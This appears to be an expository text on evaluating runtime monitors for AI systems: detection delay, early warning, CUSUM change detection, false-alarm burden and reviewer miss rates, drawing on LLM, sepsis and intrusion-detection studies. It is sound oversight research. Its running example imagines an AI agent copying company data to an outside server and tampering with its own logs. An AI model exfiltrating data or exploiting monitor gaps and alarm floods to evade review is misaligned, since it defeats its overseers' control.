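A similar problem arises when labels and scores use different units. *Epileptic seizure detection using CHB-MIT dataset* (Ali, Angelova and Karmakar, 2024) divides brain recordings into five-second segments and labels a segment as a seizure if the seizure fills at least 60% of it. A sentence-level monitor would need a different rule, because a 3-token error fills only 25% of a 12-token sentence, which the 60% rule would count as clean. Labelling a sentence as bad if it contains any error avoids this.

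A score per segment can also hide missed seizures. The seizures in the data last from 7 to 753 seconds, so the longest can count for more than dozens of short ones. Ali and colleagues therefore combine segments into events and report the share of seizures detected, which is 73% or 75% depending on how they split the patients between training and testing.

### When overlap is enough

Any overlap between an alarm and an incident is enough to count the incident as detected if one alarm leads somebody to deal with all of it. In the running example, a reviewer who receives an alarm about one of the five copying commands can open the transcript and see the other four, so it matters little whether the monitor flagged one or all five. Any overlap is also enough if an alarm suspends the agent, although this criterion ignores damage done before the first alarm. Evaluations should report the number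 of false alarms alongside incident recall, and also the share of steps under alarm if alarms can be long.

Coverage matters if the response affects only the flagged items. Suppose the monitor blocks four of the five copying commands and the agent carries on. One set of files still reaches the outside server, but the incident counts as caught under incident recall. Recall per step, or the amount of data that got out, is more informative here. Likewise, software that removes private information from a text must remove every token of a phone number, because even a few remaining digits may identify the person.

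Some systems need both measures. If reviewers see only the flagged excerpt, a single flagged step may not give them enough context to recognise the theft. The company could test this by showing reviewers the excerpts for known incidents and recording how often they reach the right verdict. If they need at least three of the five steps, the minimum overlap for scoring is three steps.

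## Detection delay and early warning

The any-overlap rule counts an alarm at the first of the five copying commands the same as an alarm at the fifth, when the last files are leaving. Detection delay distinguishes the two by counting the items from the onset of an incident to the first alarm, so an alarm at the onset has a delay of zero.

A short average delay is not enough if the monitor misses many incidents. In the running example with independent errors, the monitor catches practically every incident, with an average delay of 0.25 steps. If it instead flags either every step of an incident or none, it catches eight incidents with no delay, but the agent copies everything in the other two. Counting each miss as a delay of the full five steps makes the averages 0.25 and 1.0 steps, so the monitor has the shorter average delay when its errors are independent.

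The delay can also be negative, because some monitors raise an alarm before anything bad has happened.

### Three tasks

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) separates three tasks that a monitor might perform. In response classification, the monitor gives one verdict on a finished response. In failure detection, it raises an alarm once the failure is under way. In early warning, it raises an alarm before the failure begins, while there is still time to stop or redirect the model.

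A monitor can score well overall and still give poor early warning. De Negri and colleagues cite a test by Kamran and colleagues of the Epic Sepsis Model, hospital software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions but 0.62 over those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Over predictions made before doctors had ordered a first test or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The software probably relied in part on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

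De Negri and colleagues' evaluation protocol, PREWARN, scores all three tasks. It needs a score for every token, a labelled onset for every failure, and an error budget, and it has three steps:

1. Set the threshold on validation data, at the lowest value that keeps the error rate within the budget, and don't change it afterwards. The operator chooses which error to limit. In their test it is the share of healthy responses (those without the failure) in which the monitor raises an alarm.
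2. Run the monitor on the test responses and record every flag and the first alarm in each response.
3. Compare the flags and alarms with the onset, using the metrics below.

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of failing responses with any alarm |
| Post-onset coverage | Share of tokens from the onset onwards that the monitor flags |
| Warning coverage | Share of the 256 tokens just before the onset that it flags |
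| Pre-window coverage | Share of the tokens before those 256 that it flags |
| Early-warning rate | Among failing responses with an alarm, the share whose first alarm precedes the onset |
| Lead | Median position of the first alarm relative to the onset, in tokens (negative if before it) |

For response classification, PREWARN scores each response by its highest token score and reports AUROC and the best achievable accuracy. The early-warning rate and the lead exclude failures without an alarm, so they should be reported with the detection rate. Warning coverage should be reported with pre-window coverage, because a monitor that flags more overall will also flag more of the warning window.

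### Repetition loops in three models

De Negri and colleagues tested PREWARN on repetition loops, in which a model repeats a phrase or pattern until it reaches its length limit. They gave 3,630 prompts to Apertus-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct and sampled ten responses to each prompt from each model, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A language model labelled the responses that hit the limit and quoted the start of each loop, and human reviewers checked its labels in the test data. Loops occurred in 3.2%, 7.8% and 8.6% of the three models' main test responses, respectively.

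They trained two kinds of probe. A frozen probe uses the model's own activations at one layer. An adapted probe also trains small additional weights in the layers below, and running it requires a second pass through those layers. For comparison, they included six rules that need no training. One of these, the length rule, flags only the last token of a response that hits the limit. These are results with a budget of 5% of healthy responses:

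| Model and monitor | AUROC | Warning coverage | Pre-window coverage | Early-warning rate | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, length rule | 0.9990 | 0% | 0% | 0% | +3,276 |
| Apertus, frozen probe | 0.9994 | 19% | 6% | 66% | −172 |
| Apertus, adapted probe | 0.9982 | 58% | 40% | 72% | −232 |
| Llama, length rule | 0.9988 | 0% | 0% | 0% | +2,958 |
| Llama, frozen probe | 0.9986 | 9% | 3% | 59% | −137 |
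| Llama, adapted probe | 0.9948 | 46% | 23% | 58% | −182 |
| Mistral, length rule | 0.9995 | 0% | 0% | 0% | +3,688 |
| Mistral, frozen probe | 0.9916 | 3% | 5% | 26% | +108 |
| Mistral, adapted probe | 0.9952 | 22% | 21% | 39% | +44 |

The length rule, which flags responses that reach the token limit, has a nearly perfect AUROC because every looping response reaches the limit and hardly any healthy response does. But it can never give early warning, because it fires only after the loop has used all the remaining tokens.

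Alarms placed at random with the same budget would have early-warning rates of 25%, 34% and 17% on the three models. The probes for Apertus and Llama do much better. On Mistral, most first alarms come after the onset, and the probes flag the warning window about as often as earlier text, so they give no clear sign of an approaching loop. They still detect 99% of Mistral's loops, so they are useful for stopping a loop but not for preventing one.

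The adapted probes flag far more of the warning window than the frozen probes, but their early-warning rates are about the same as the frozen probes' on both Apertus and Llama. The early-warning rate counts only the first alarm in a response, and many of the extra flags come in responses that already had an alarm. On Apertus, a simple rule that measures repeated words flags 23% of the warning window, which is also more than the frozen probe flags. But the rule flags 15% of the earlier text too, and its early-warning rate is only 27%, close to that of random alarms.

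### Why AUROC predicts warning poorly

De Negri and colleagues trained probes for Apertus in 27 ways and ranked them by several metrics. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The ranking by AUROC on validation data agreed only weakly with the ranking by warning coverage on test data (tau = 0.33, or about two-thirds of pairs in the same order). The ranking by warning coverage on validation data agreed almost completely with that test ranking (0.94). Noise in AUROC doesn't explain the weak agreement, because the AUROC rankings on validation and test data were similar (0.79).

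A further experiment shows that AUROC can't distinguish a monitor that gives early warning from one that doesn't. AUROC depends only on the highest token score in each response, not on where that token is. De Negri and colleagues shuffled the scores within each response, which left AUROC unchanged but moved many flags from the loop to the text before it. With a 1% budget, the early-warning rate rose to at least 95%. When they kept only the highest score in each response, the rate fell to 2% or less, again with the same AUROC. Neither altered monitor could run on a live model.

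The warning coverage lost by choosing a monitor by AUROC varies. At one layer of Apertus, a developer choosing by AUROC would pick a frozen probe with less than a third of the adapted probe's warning coverage, although the two differ in AUROC by only 0.0003. Among frozen probes, the one with the best warning coverage has only 1.2 times the coverage of the one with the best AUROC. Loops are unusually easy to recognise in a finished response. AUROC might be a better guide for failures on which monitors' scores are more spread out, but PREWARN has so far been tested only on loops.

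### What the warning results depend on

Lowering the false-alarm budget from 5% to 1% cut the frozen probes' early-warning rates to 43% on Apertus, 18% on Llama and 8% on Mistral, and the median first alarm came after the onset on all three. On programming and medical prompts, which were absent from training, the frozen probes warned before only 20% of the loops they flagged on Llama and 12% on Mistral, even at the 5% budget. They raised false alarms in under 1% of healthy responses to those prompts, so the threshold was stricter than the budget required.

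Requiring consecutive flags doesn't make the alarm come earlier, even though it allows a lower threshold. PREWARN sets a new threshold for each rule, and few healthy responses contain 64 flags in a row, so that rule can use a lower threshold within the same 5% budget. For the frozen probe on Mistral, requiring 64 consecutive flags raised warning coverage from 3% to 41%, but the early-warning rate stayed at 26% and the median first alarm moved from 108 to 114 tokens after the onset. Many of the added flags came before a run was long enough to trigger an alarm, so warning coverage counted them even though nobody would have acted on them.

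Lead times depend on which token is labeled as the onset. De Negri and colleagues use the first token of the first loop, before any repetition is visible. Using the first repeat instead would make every alarm earlier relative to the onset, and might turn some of Mistral's late alarms into warnings. The onset labels are also imprecise. On Apertus, the language model placed 10 of 139 onsets between 380 and 1,250 tokens later than the reviewer did, so alarms raised inside the loop but before the model's label would have counted as warnings. The reviewers' corrections lowered warning coverage by up to 5 percentage points on the main Apertus test. Only one reviewer read each response, so the rate of agreement between reviewers is unknown.

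Part of the apparent warning may come from response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin later than a healthy response would have ended, so a probe that partly tracks length would seem to anticipate them. De Negri and colleagues also note that a response that loops and then stops by itself counts as healthy, which makes some correct alarms look false. They didn't test whether the probes can tell a loop from useful repetition, such as a long enumeration. They chose their training method using only loops, so detecting other failures may need a different method.

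### Quickest change detection

Statisticians have studied the trade-off between delay and false alarms since the 1950s, originally for quality control. In the basic problem, called quickest change detection, measurements follow one distribution until an unknown moment and another distribution afterwards. The aim is to notice the change quickly with few false alarms. If *T* is the item at which the alarm comes and *o* is the onset, the two quantities of interest are

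average run length = average of *T* when no incident ever starts

expected delay = average of max(0, *T* − *o*) when an incident starts at *o*.

The usual goal is the shortest delay for an average run length of at least γ clean items.

The best-known alarm rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ln(*p*₁(*x*ₜ) ÷ *p*₀(*x*ₜ))).

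Here *x*ₜ is the measurement at item *t*, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are its probabilities for bad and good items. The total rises when an item looks bad, falls when it looks good, and never drops below zero, so a long clean stretch doesn't offset later evidence. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold *h*. Setting *h* = ln γ is enough to keep the average run length at γ or more, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work.

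Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that no rule can do much better when false alarms are rare. For large γ,

expected delay ≥ approximately ln γ ÷ *D*,

where *D* is the average of ln(*p*₁ ÷ *p*₀) over bad items, or the evidence that one bad item provides. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes this as the first optimality result for the worst-case version of the problem. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) relates. That criterion takes the delay for the worst possible onset and the worst possible measurements before it, which the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) considers pessimistic. Moshe Pollak's alternative keeps only the worst onset.

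CUSUM can also combine flags. In the running example, a flag is 800 times as likely on a bad step as on a good one, so it adds ln 800 = 6.7 to the total. An unflagged step subtracts 1.6. A bad step therefore adds 5.0 on average (0.8 × 6.7 − 0.2 × 1.6). For an average run length of 100,000 steps, the threshold is 11.5, and Lorden's bound is 11.5 ÷ 5.0, or 2.3 steps. At that threshold, two flags trigger an alarm if at most one unflagged step lies between them (6.7 − 1.6 + 6.7 = 11.8).

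If errors are independent, this CUSUM rule catches 9.8 of the ten incidents with about 0.8 false alarms a day, while requiring two flags in a row catches 9.4 with about 0.4. The company might well prefer CUSUM on those figures, but if false flags come in runs of five, every run triggers an alarm under both rules. Lai extended the theory to dependent data, where *p*₁ and *p*₀ have to take the preceding items into account. The basic theory also assumes that a change is permanent, whereas the company's incidents end after five steps.

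### How quickly a monitor can notice a hallucination

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied this theory to RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. Of the 2,700 answers in the test set, 943 contain at least one hallucination. In the training data, 0.4% of clean tokens come just before a hallucination. Hallucinated tokens are followed by another hallucinated token 90.7% of the time, so the average hallucinated passage is about 11 tokens long.

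Each token has 33 measurements, including how probable the model found it. Itkin estimates that one hallucinated token provides evidence of *D* = 3.5. With an average run length of 100 tokens, Lorden's bound gives a minimum delay of ln 100 ÷ 3.5, or 1.3 tokens. The detectors were much slower at the same average run length:

| Detector | Average delay among onsets caught | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
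| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, threshold on its score | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The fastest detector also catches the fewest onsets. Even when it fires, its average delay is about as long as the average hallucinated passage. Itkin therefore also reports a delay that counts all the tokens left in the answer when a detector misses an onset. This delay is 56 to 66 tokens. According to the paper's summary, every detector catches under a third of onsets, but the results show 40% for the boosted trees.

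Recall is low partly because the task is difficult and partly because Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as a miss. When the average run length rises from 50 to 200 tokens, the recall of the recurrent network with CUSUM rises from 19% to 32%. A stricter threshold can't make a detector more sensitive, so recall probably rises because fewer early alarms are counted as misses.

An average run length of 100 tokens also allows many false alarms. It corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, and the answers average about 120 tokens. If false alarms are independent, about 70% of clean answers would contain at least one. Itkin points out that keeping false alarms to 1% of clean answers would require a rate of about 0.01% per token. PREWARN's budget of 5% per response is about as strict, because a monitor that flagged tokens at random could flag only about one in 10,000 to stay within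 it. Lorden's bound on delay rises slowly as the false-alarm rate falls, reaching 2.6 tokens at 0.01%, but the delay of actual detectors might increase much more.

Going from the linear classifier to the recurrent network with CUSUM shortens the delay by 19.3 tokens. Itkin attributes most of this reduction, 12.9 tokens, to a better score for each token and 4.5 to accumulating evidence. The remaining 1.9 are within the margin of error. The recurrent network's score captures only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token. Substituting 0.78 for *D* gives a delay of 5.9 tokens, about half the actual 11.5. Rescaling the score doesn't help, because it changes the score equally on good and bad tokens.

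The 1.3-token minimum is too rough to be a realistic target. Itkin's estimate of *D* assumes that each measurement is normally distributed and independent of the others. A CUSUM rule built on the same assumption had a detection delay of about 41 tokens. An estimate that doesn't assume normality gives a minimum of 1.6 tokens, but both estimates treat successive tokens as independent. Since neighbouring tokens share information, the true minimum is probably higher.

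### Streaming guards for harmful text

In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) compare three monitors that check text for harm as a model writes it. Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate language model, SingProbe is a probe, and ToRA, their own design, adds small adapters to the model that writes the text. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% or 1% of 1,703 safe responses. They then replayed 813 unsafe responses, each with its first unsafe sentence labelled.

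| Budget and monitor | Unsafe responses detected | First flag inside the unsafe passage | Median delay | False alarms on other safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 77.1% | 7 tokens | 8.6% |
| 5%, SingProbe | 71.8% | 61.5% | 7 tokens | 4.8% |
| 5%, ToRA | 83.6% | 75.6% | 5 tokens | 8.3% |
| 1%, Qwen3Guard-Stream | 61.0% | 43.3% | 17 tokens | 1.9% |
| 1%, SingProbe | 48.5% | 37.0% | 12 tokens | 1.3% |
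| 1%, ToRA | 59.5% | 50.2% | 8.3 tokens | 1.8% |

At the 1% budget, SingProbe seems faster than Qwen3Guard-Stream, but it misses more than half of the unsafe responses, so it would have no finite median delay if those misses counted as never detected. On the other safe responses, Qwen3Guard-Stream and ToRA exceeded the 5% budget by a wide margin while SingProbe stayed within it, which may explain part of those two monitors' higher detection rates. Zibakhsh and colleagues add that Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two unsafe tokens in a row and ToRA only one, so some of the difference in delay may come from the alarm rule.

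Training experiments with ToRA confirm that a monitor for harmful text can classify finished responses well but still miss most harm during streaming. When trained only on verdicts for complete texts, ToRA detected 19.9% of unsafe responses during streaming at the 5% budget. Adding labels at 128 positions within each response raised this to 83.5%, while F1 on finished responses stayed near 81.5%. Including the position of the onset in the training labels made detection faster. In a single trial without it, ToRA detected 85.0% of unsafe responses, but with a median delay of 25 tokens.

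Other papers measure earliness from the beginning of the response. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* stops harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. It catches about half of them in the first 10% and over 80% in the first 30%. Harmful responses in that dataset average about 416 words, so 18% is about 75 words. These figures measure how much text the monitor cuts off, but not its delay, because the harm may have begun at the first word or not yet begun at the 75th. Waiting for *k* = 10 flagged tokens instead of *k* = 1 raises precision on harmful responses from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowers recall from about 0.99 to 0.91.

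When a monitor checks whole sentences, its delay is measured in sentences. One version of the sentence-level guard by Yu and colleagues detects 54% of unsafe responses within one sentence, 90% within two and 96% within four. Its F1 on complete responses is 98.6%. The delay matters less for this guard because users see only sentences that have passed the check.

### Warning or false alarm

Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as a miss, while PREWARN counts it as a success. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* counts a hit only when the first flag falls inside the annotated unsafe sentence, which happens in nearly 86% of cases. *NExT-Guard* treats earlier flags as errors. Its annotators marked the onset in 300 responses. The 8B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream and a 7B monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* tended to stop these responses before that point, which *NExT-Guard* interprets as a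 premature reaction to keywords.

PREWARN would credit a monitor with early warning whether it reacted to the topic or to a cue that the response would turn harmful. The 300 responses can't distinguish these cases because all of them contain unsafe text. Evaluators would also need harmless responses with similar openings. If a monitor stops those just as often, it is reacting to the topic, but if it stops mainly the responses that later turn harmful, it has detected a useful cue. *From Judgment to Interference* describes a possible cue in a response that calls poaching illegal and then continues with "However" before offering instructions.

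De Negri and colleagues compare how often probes flag tokens before a loop and in healthy responses. On Apertus, the adapted probes flag more tokens long before a loop than at any of the first 2,048 positions of healthy responses, which suggests that they detect responses that will fail. On Llama, flagging reaches the same level in long healthy responses, so length could explain it.

Even a useful warning is often wrong when failures are rare. Out of 1,000 Apertus responses, about 32 would loop, and the frozen probe would raise an alarm before 21 of them. It would also raise an alarm in about 54 healthy responses, so only 28% of the alarms raised before any loop would be followed by one. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the model rewrite its last paragraph, but much less so if it discards a customer's finished work.

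Suppose the company's monitor raises an alarm when an agent opens a file containing a password, two steps before the agent starts copying data. If software pauses the agent in response, the alarm prevents the theft and should count as a success. But a reviewer who opens the transcript immediately would see only an agent reading a file, and might dismiss the case just before the theft begins. For alarms that go to reviewers, the company should test whether the evidence available at that moment is enough for a correct verdict. It should also decide before the test how early an alarm can come and still count, because an alarm at step 3 probably has nothing to do with a theft at step 35.

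Evaluators need complete recordings to tell a correct early warning from a false alarm. If the monitor stops the agent before the misbehavior begins, nobody can observe whether it would have happened, so both cases leave the same record. Evaluators can avoid this problem by replaying finished transcripts through the monitor without letting it intervene.

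## Alarm burden and the people who review alarms

The alarm burden is the number of alarms together with the time they take or the disruption they cause. An alarm raised two steps before a theft does little good if reviewers don't read it until the next morning, and how long it waits depends on how many other alarms they have to read, including false ones.

Suppose the company's reviewers open every transcript that contains a flag and spend 10 minutes on it. If errors are independent, they open 392 clean transcripts a day and ten with an incident. If the false flags instead come in runs of five, with each run in a different transcript, while hits stay independent, they open only 80 clean transcripts a day.

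| Measure | Independent errors | False flags in runs of five |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 402 | 90 |
| False alarms per 1,000 transcripts | 39 | 8 |
| False alarms per hour | 16 | 3 |
| Precision per alarm | 2.5% | 11% |
| Alarms reviewed per incident found | 40 | 9 |
| Reviewer hours per day | 67 | 15 |
| Clean transcripts interrupted, if alarms block | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Legitimate customers blocked in a month | 63% | 18% |

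The last row assumes that each customer runs 25 clean transcripts a month and that any flag suspends the account. Reviewing the alarms in the first column would take more than eight people reading all day, and reviewing those in the second would take two. If hits also cluster, reviewers open 88 transcripts and the monitor finds only eight incidents.

The 10 minutes is an average that the company should measure. If reviewers could dismiss a false alarm in one minute but needed an hour for a real incident, the 402 alarms would take 16.5 hours instead of 67, and most of that time would go to real incidents.

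Seizure detection researchers often report false alarms per hour of recording. In *EEG-based neonatal seizure detection with Support Vector Machines*, Temko, Thomas and colleagues (2011) used 267 hours of brain recordings from 17 newborns, with 705 seizures. Their software found about 89% of the seizures at one false alarm an hour, 96% at two and nearly all at four. Going from one to two adds about five false alarms for each extra seizure found, and going from two to four adds about 19. The average at four an hour is only about 1.5 false alarms per seizure, so it greatly understates how many false alarms are added to find the last few.

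This measure counts false alarms per hour of one baby's recording, so a nurse responsible for ten babies would get ten times as many per hour. The hospital recorded 55 babies, and the 17 were the ones who had seizures. On a ward that monitored all 55, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

*Adaptive Remote Sensing Paradigm for Real-Time Alerting of Convulsive Epileptic Seizures* (Kalitzin, 2023) counts false alarms per day. A camera system watching one patient in a care facility raised 57 known false alarms in 230 days, or about one every four days. The paper reports a "specificity" of 70%, but that figure is precision, the share of checked alarms that were real seizures.

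### Precision and the base rate

Dividing correct alarms by false ones separates the monitor's performance from the base rate. With recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b* now measured per transcript,

correct alarms ÷ false alarms = (*r* ÷ *f*) × (*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)).

The first factor depends on the monitor, and the second depends on the traffic. If errors are independent, the company's monitor catches nearly every incident and wrongly flags 3.9% of clean transcripts, so the first factor is about 25. The second is 1 ÷ 999. The monitor therefore raises one correct alarm for every 39 false ones, a precision of 2.5%.

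On a benchmark where half the transcripts contain an incident, the second factor is 1, and the same monitor has a precision of 96%. To reach even 50% precision in real traffic, the company would have to cut false alarms to 0.1% of clean transcripts, about a fortieth of the present rate. Better recall can't help, because the monitor already catches nearly everything.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves about ten records. If ten records count as one event, two of the 100,000 daily events are intrusions.

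Axelsson assumed that intrusion-detection software checks 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions, and hoped later work would replace these figures with measurements. If the software catches both intrusions and wrongly flags one event in 100,000, it raises one false alarm a day, and two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still correct. But if it wrongly flags one event in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are correct even if it catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software.

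*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. According to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model sent alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. These figures give a recall of 33%, a false-alarm rate of 17% and a precision of 12%. If half of the stays had involved sepsis, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of 66%.

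How the labels are defined also matters here. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's own analysis isn't wrong but defines sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise.

### Alerts in hospitals

Epic has since replaced the model with a version that ranks patients better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. With each system's threshold set so that the model caught 60% of cases, precision per visit was between 13% and 26%.

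The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. If each score is counted separately, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. In a simulation, silencing further alerts on a patient for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of counting on 31,951 hospital stays. They found six false alerts for every correct one when they counted each stay once, and 24 when they assessed predictions hour by hour. Silencing alerts for eight hours lowered AUROC in the hourly analysis from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. The researchers think that early false alerts silenced alerts nearer the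 onset of sepsis.

Neither study measured how staff react to so many alerts. Tuttle and colleagues judge that a ratio of 24 to 1 is probably unsustainable. Axelsson likewise believed that low precision would teach a security officer to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to check them all. He mentions that security specialists have long advised bypassing electronic alarms during the day, when guards are used to false alarms.

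This loss of trust, often called the cry-wolf effect, depends on the share of alarms that are false. Alarm fatigue, in which people respond less because there are too many alarms, can occur even if most are correct. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes a case in which volume alone may have caused alarm fatigue. The University of Michigan paused the Epic model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses reported too many. The paper suggests that the model may have become less accurate with the new disease, but adds that even accurate alerts are disruptive when resources are short. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Pausing all alerts also stops the correct ones, so a high alarm burden can reduce recall to zero.

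### Looking for something rare

A reviewer who opens every alarm may still overlook real incidents because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed people pictures resembling X-rayed luggage and asked them to look for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's ability to tell them from other objects didn't reliably change, but people became more willing to answer that no target was present. This shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. Professionals such as radiologists didn't reliably differ from novices.

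The true shift may be smaller than reported, because small studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that researchers left weaker results unpublished. The shift was larger when people learned after each picture whether they had been right, probably because this showed them how rare the targets were. Alarm reviewers may rarely get feedback that quickly.

Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to people answering too quickly, and finds that they can correct these mistakes if given the chance. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the chance to correct an answer didn't eliminate the tendency to miss rare targets.

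Most of the rare-target conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, a range that includes the company's 2.5% of alarms. But alarm reviewers read transcripts instead of searching pictures, have minutes instead of seconds, and know which step the monitor flagged. The experiments are therefore a reason to test reviewers, but a weak basis for predicting how many incidents they will miss.

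If reviewers do miss incidents, the figure that counts is

recall after review = monitor's recall × reviewers' recall.

Suppose reviewers missed 30% of the real incidents flagged to them when 2.5% of alarms were correct, and 7% when half were correct. The present monitor raises 402 alarms and catches all ten incidents, of which reviewers would recognise seven. A stricter monitor that caught eight incidents with eight false alarms would raise only 16 alarms, and reviewers would recognise 7.4 incidents on average. The miss rates are borrowed from work on luggage pictures, but the example illustrates how a monitor with lower recall could leave fewer incidents undiscovered.

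Some kinds of incident are much rarer than incidents as a whole. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game whose players looked for 78 illegal items. Players had a detection rate of 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the gap could be because the rare items were harder to recognise. In the company's queue, reviewers who see a password theft every day might still miss the one agent in a year that tampers with its own logs.

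Managers can make targets less rare by planting known ones. Airport screening systems already project fictitious weapons into images of real bags and notify the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who looked for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. Adding displays with planted Ts and feedback raised the share of the other Ts that students found, without noticeably raising false alarms. Spreading the planted Ts through the session worked about as well as inserting a mid-session block in which half the trials contained a T.

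In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on its share of the planted targets. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work by making the target seem more common, and that they must resemble the real ones. Reviewers of AI transcripts would therefore need planted examples of every serious type of incident.

To raise the share of real or planted incidents from 2.5% to 10%, the company would have to add 34 planted cases to its 402 alarms. Reviewing them would take almost six more hours a day, but the company would also learn how many of the planted incidents its reviewers recognise. Other remedies have a weaker record. Becker and colleagues cite mixed results from having two people search each image, and failures from making people wait before they answer.

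### Alarm limits in control rooms

Refineries and power stations have guidelines for how many alarms one operator should get. The best known is Publication 191, *Alarm Systems* (fourth edition, 2024), from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). Accounts of earlier editions give a benchmark of at most one alarm per 10 minutes in normal operation, or 144 a day.

Many plants exceed the benchmark. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) lists averages of 1,200 alarms a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports that about a third of 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals met the benchmark, and about another quarter had one to two alarms per 10 minutes. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* sets looser limits. It recommends fewer than 288 alarms a day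 per operator and calls for action above 432.

The company's 402 alarms would be nearly three times EEMUA's benchmark for a single operator. At 10 minutes per alarm, one person working around the clock could review 144 a day, so the company needs three reviewers on duty at all times. The benchmark is also 144, but this is a coincidence. A control-room operator may deal with an alarm in seconds or have to monitor it for hours, so the company should set its own limit from measured review times.

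A daily average also hides surges. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics*, which draws on the American alarm standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA's guide, defines an alarm flood as more alarms than the operator can manage, for example more than 10 in 10 minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below 5 in 10 minutes.

Suppose an update to the agents' software causes 200 false alarms in two hours, or about 17 every 10 minutes. Three reviewers would finish 36 in that time and have 164 left, which is nine hours of work even if no more arrived. If they read alarms in order of arrival, an alarm about a theft, raised at the end of the surge, would wait nine hours. The company should therefore report its busiest 10 minutes and its longest wait as well as the daily total. The Energy Institute also looks at the busiest 10 minutes, comparing a benchmark of 10 alarms with 220 in oil and gas and 350 in power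 generation.

### Users whose work stops

Alarms that block agents also burden the customers whose work stops. If each of the 392 falsely flagged transcripts waits two hours for a reviewer, customers lose 784 hours a day, while reviewers spend only 65 hours on these cases.

Changes that help reviewers may do nothing for customers. Grouping 50 alarms about the same dummy password saves reviewers 49 readings, but all 50 agents stay blocked until somebody clears the group. Letting agents continue during the review spares customers the wait but doesn't reduce the number of alarms reviewers have to read.

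The harm from a false block also depends on what the agent can do next. Anthropic puts false blocks in Claude Code at 0.4% of actions, and after each one the agent typically just has to retry. A chatbot that wrongly refuses a medical question, however, may leave the user with no answer. Refusal rates are comparable only between systems that count the same unit and give users similar ways to continue.

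Averages can hide the fact that a few groups bear most of the burden. Tuttle and colleagues list the sepsis model's results by age:

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 8.9% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32.2% | 14% |

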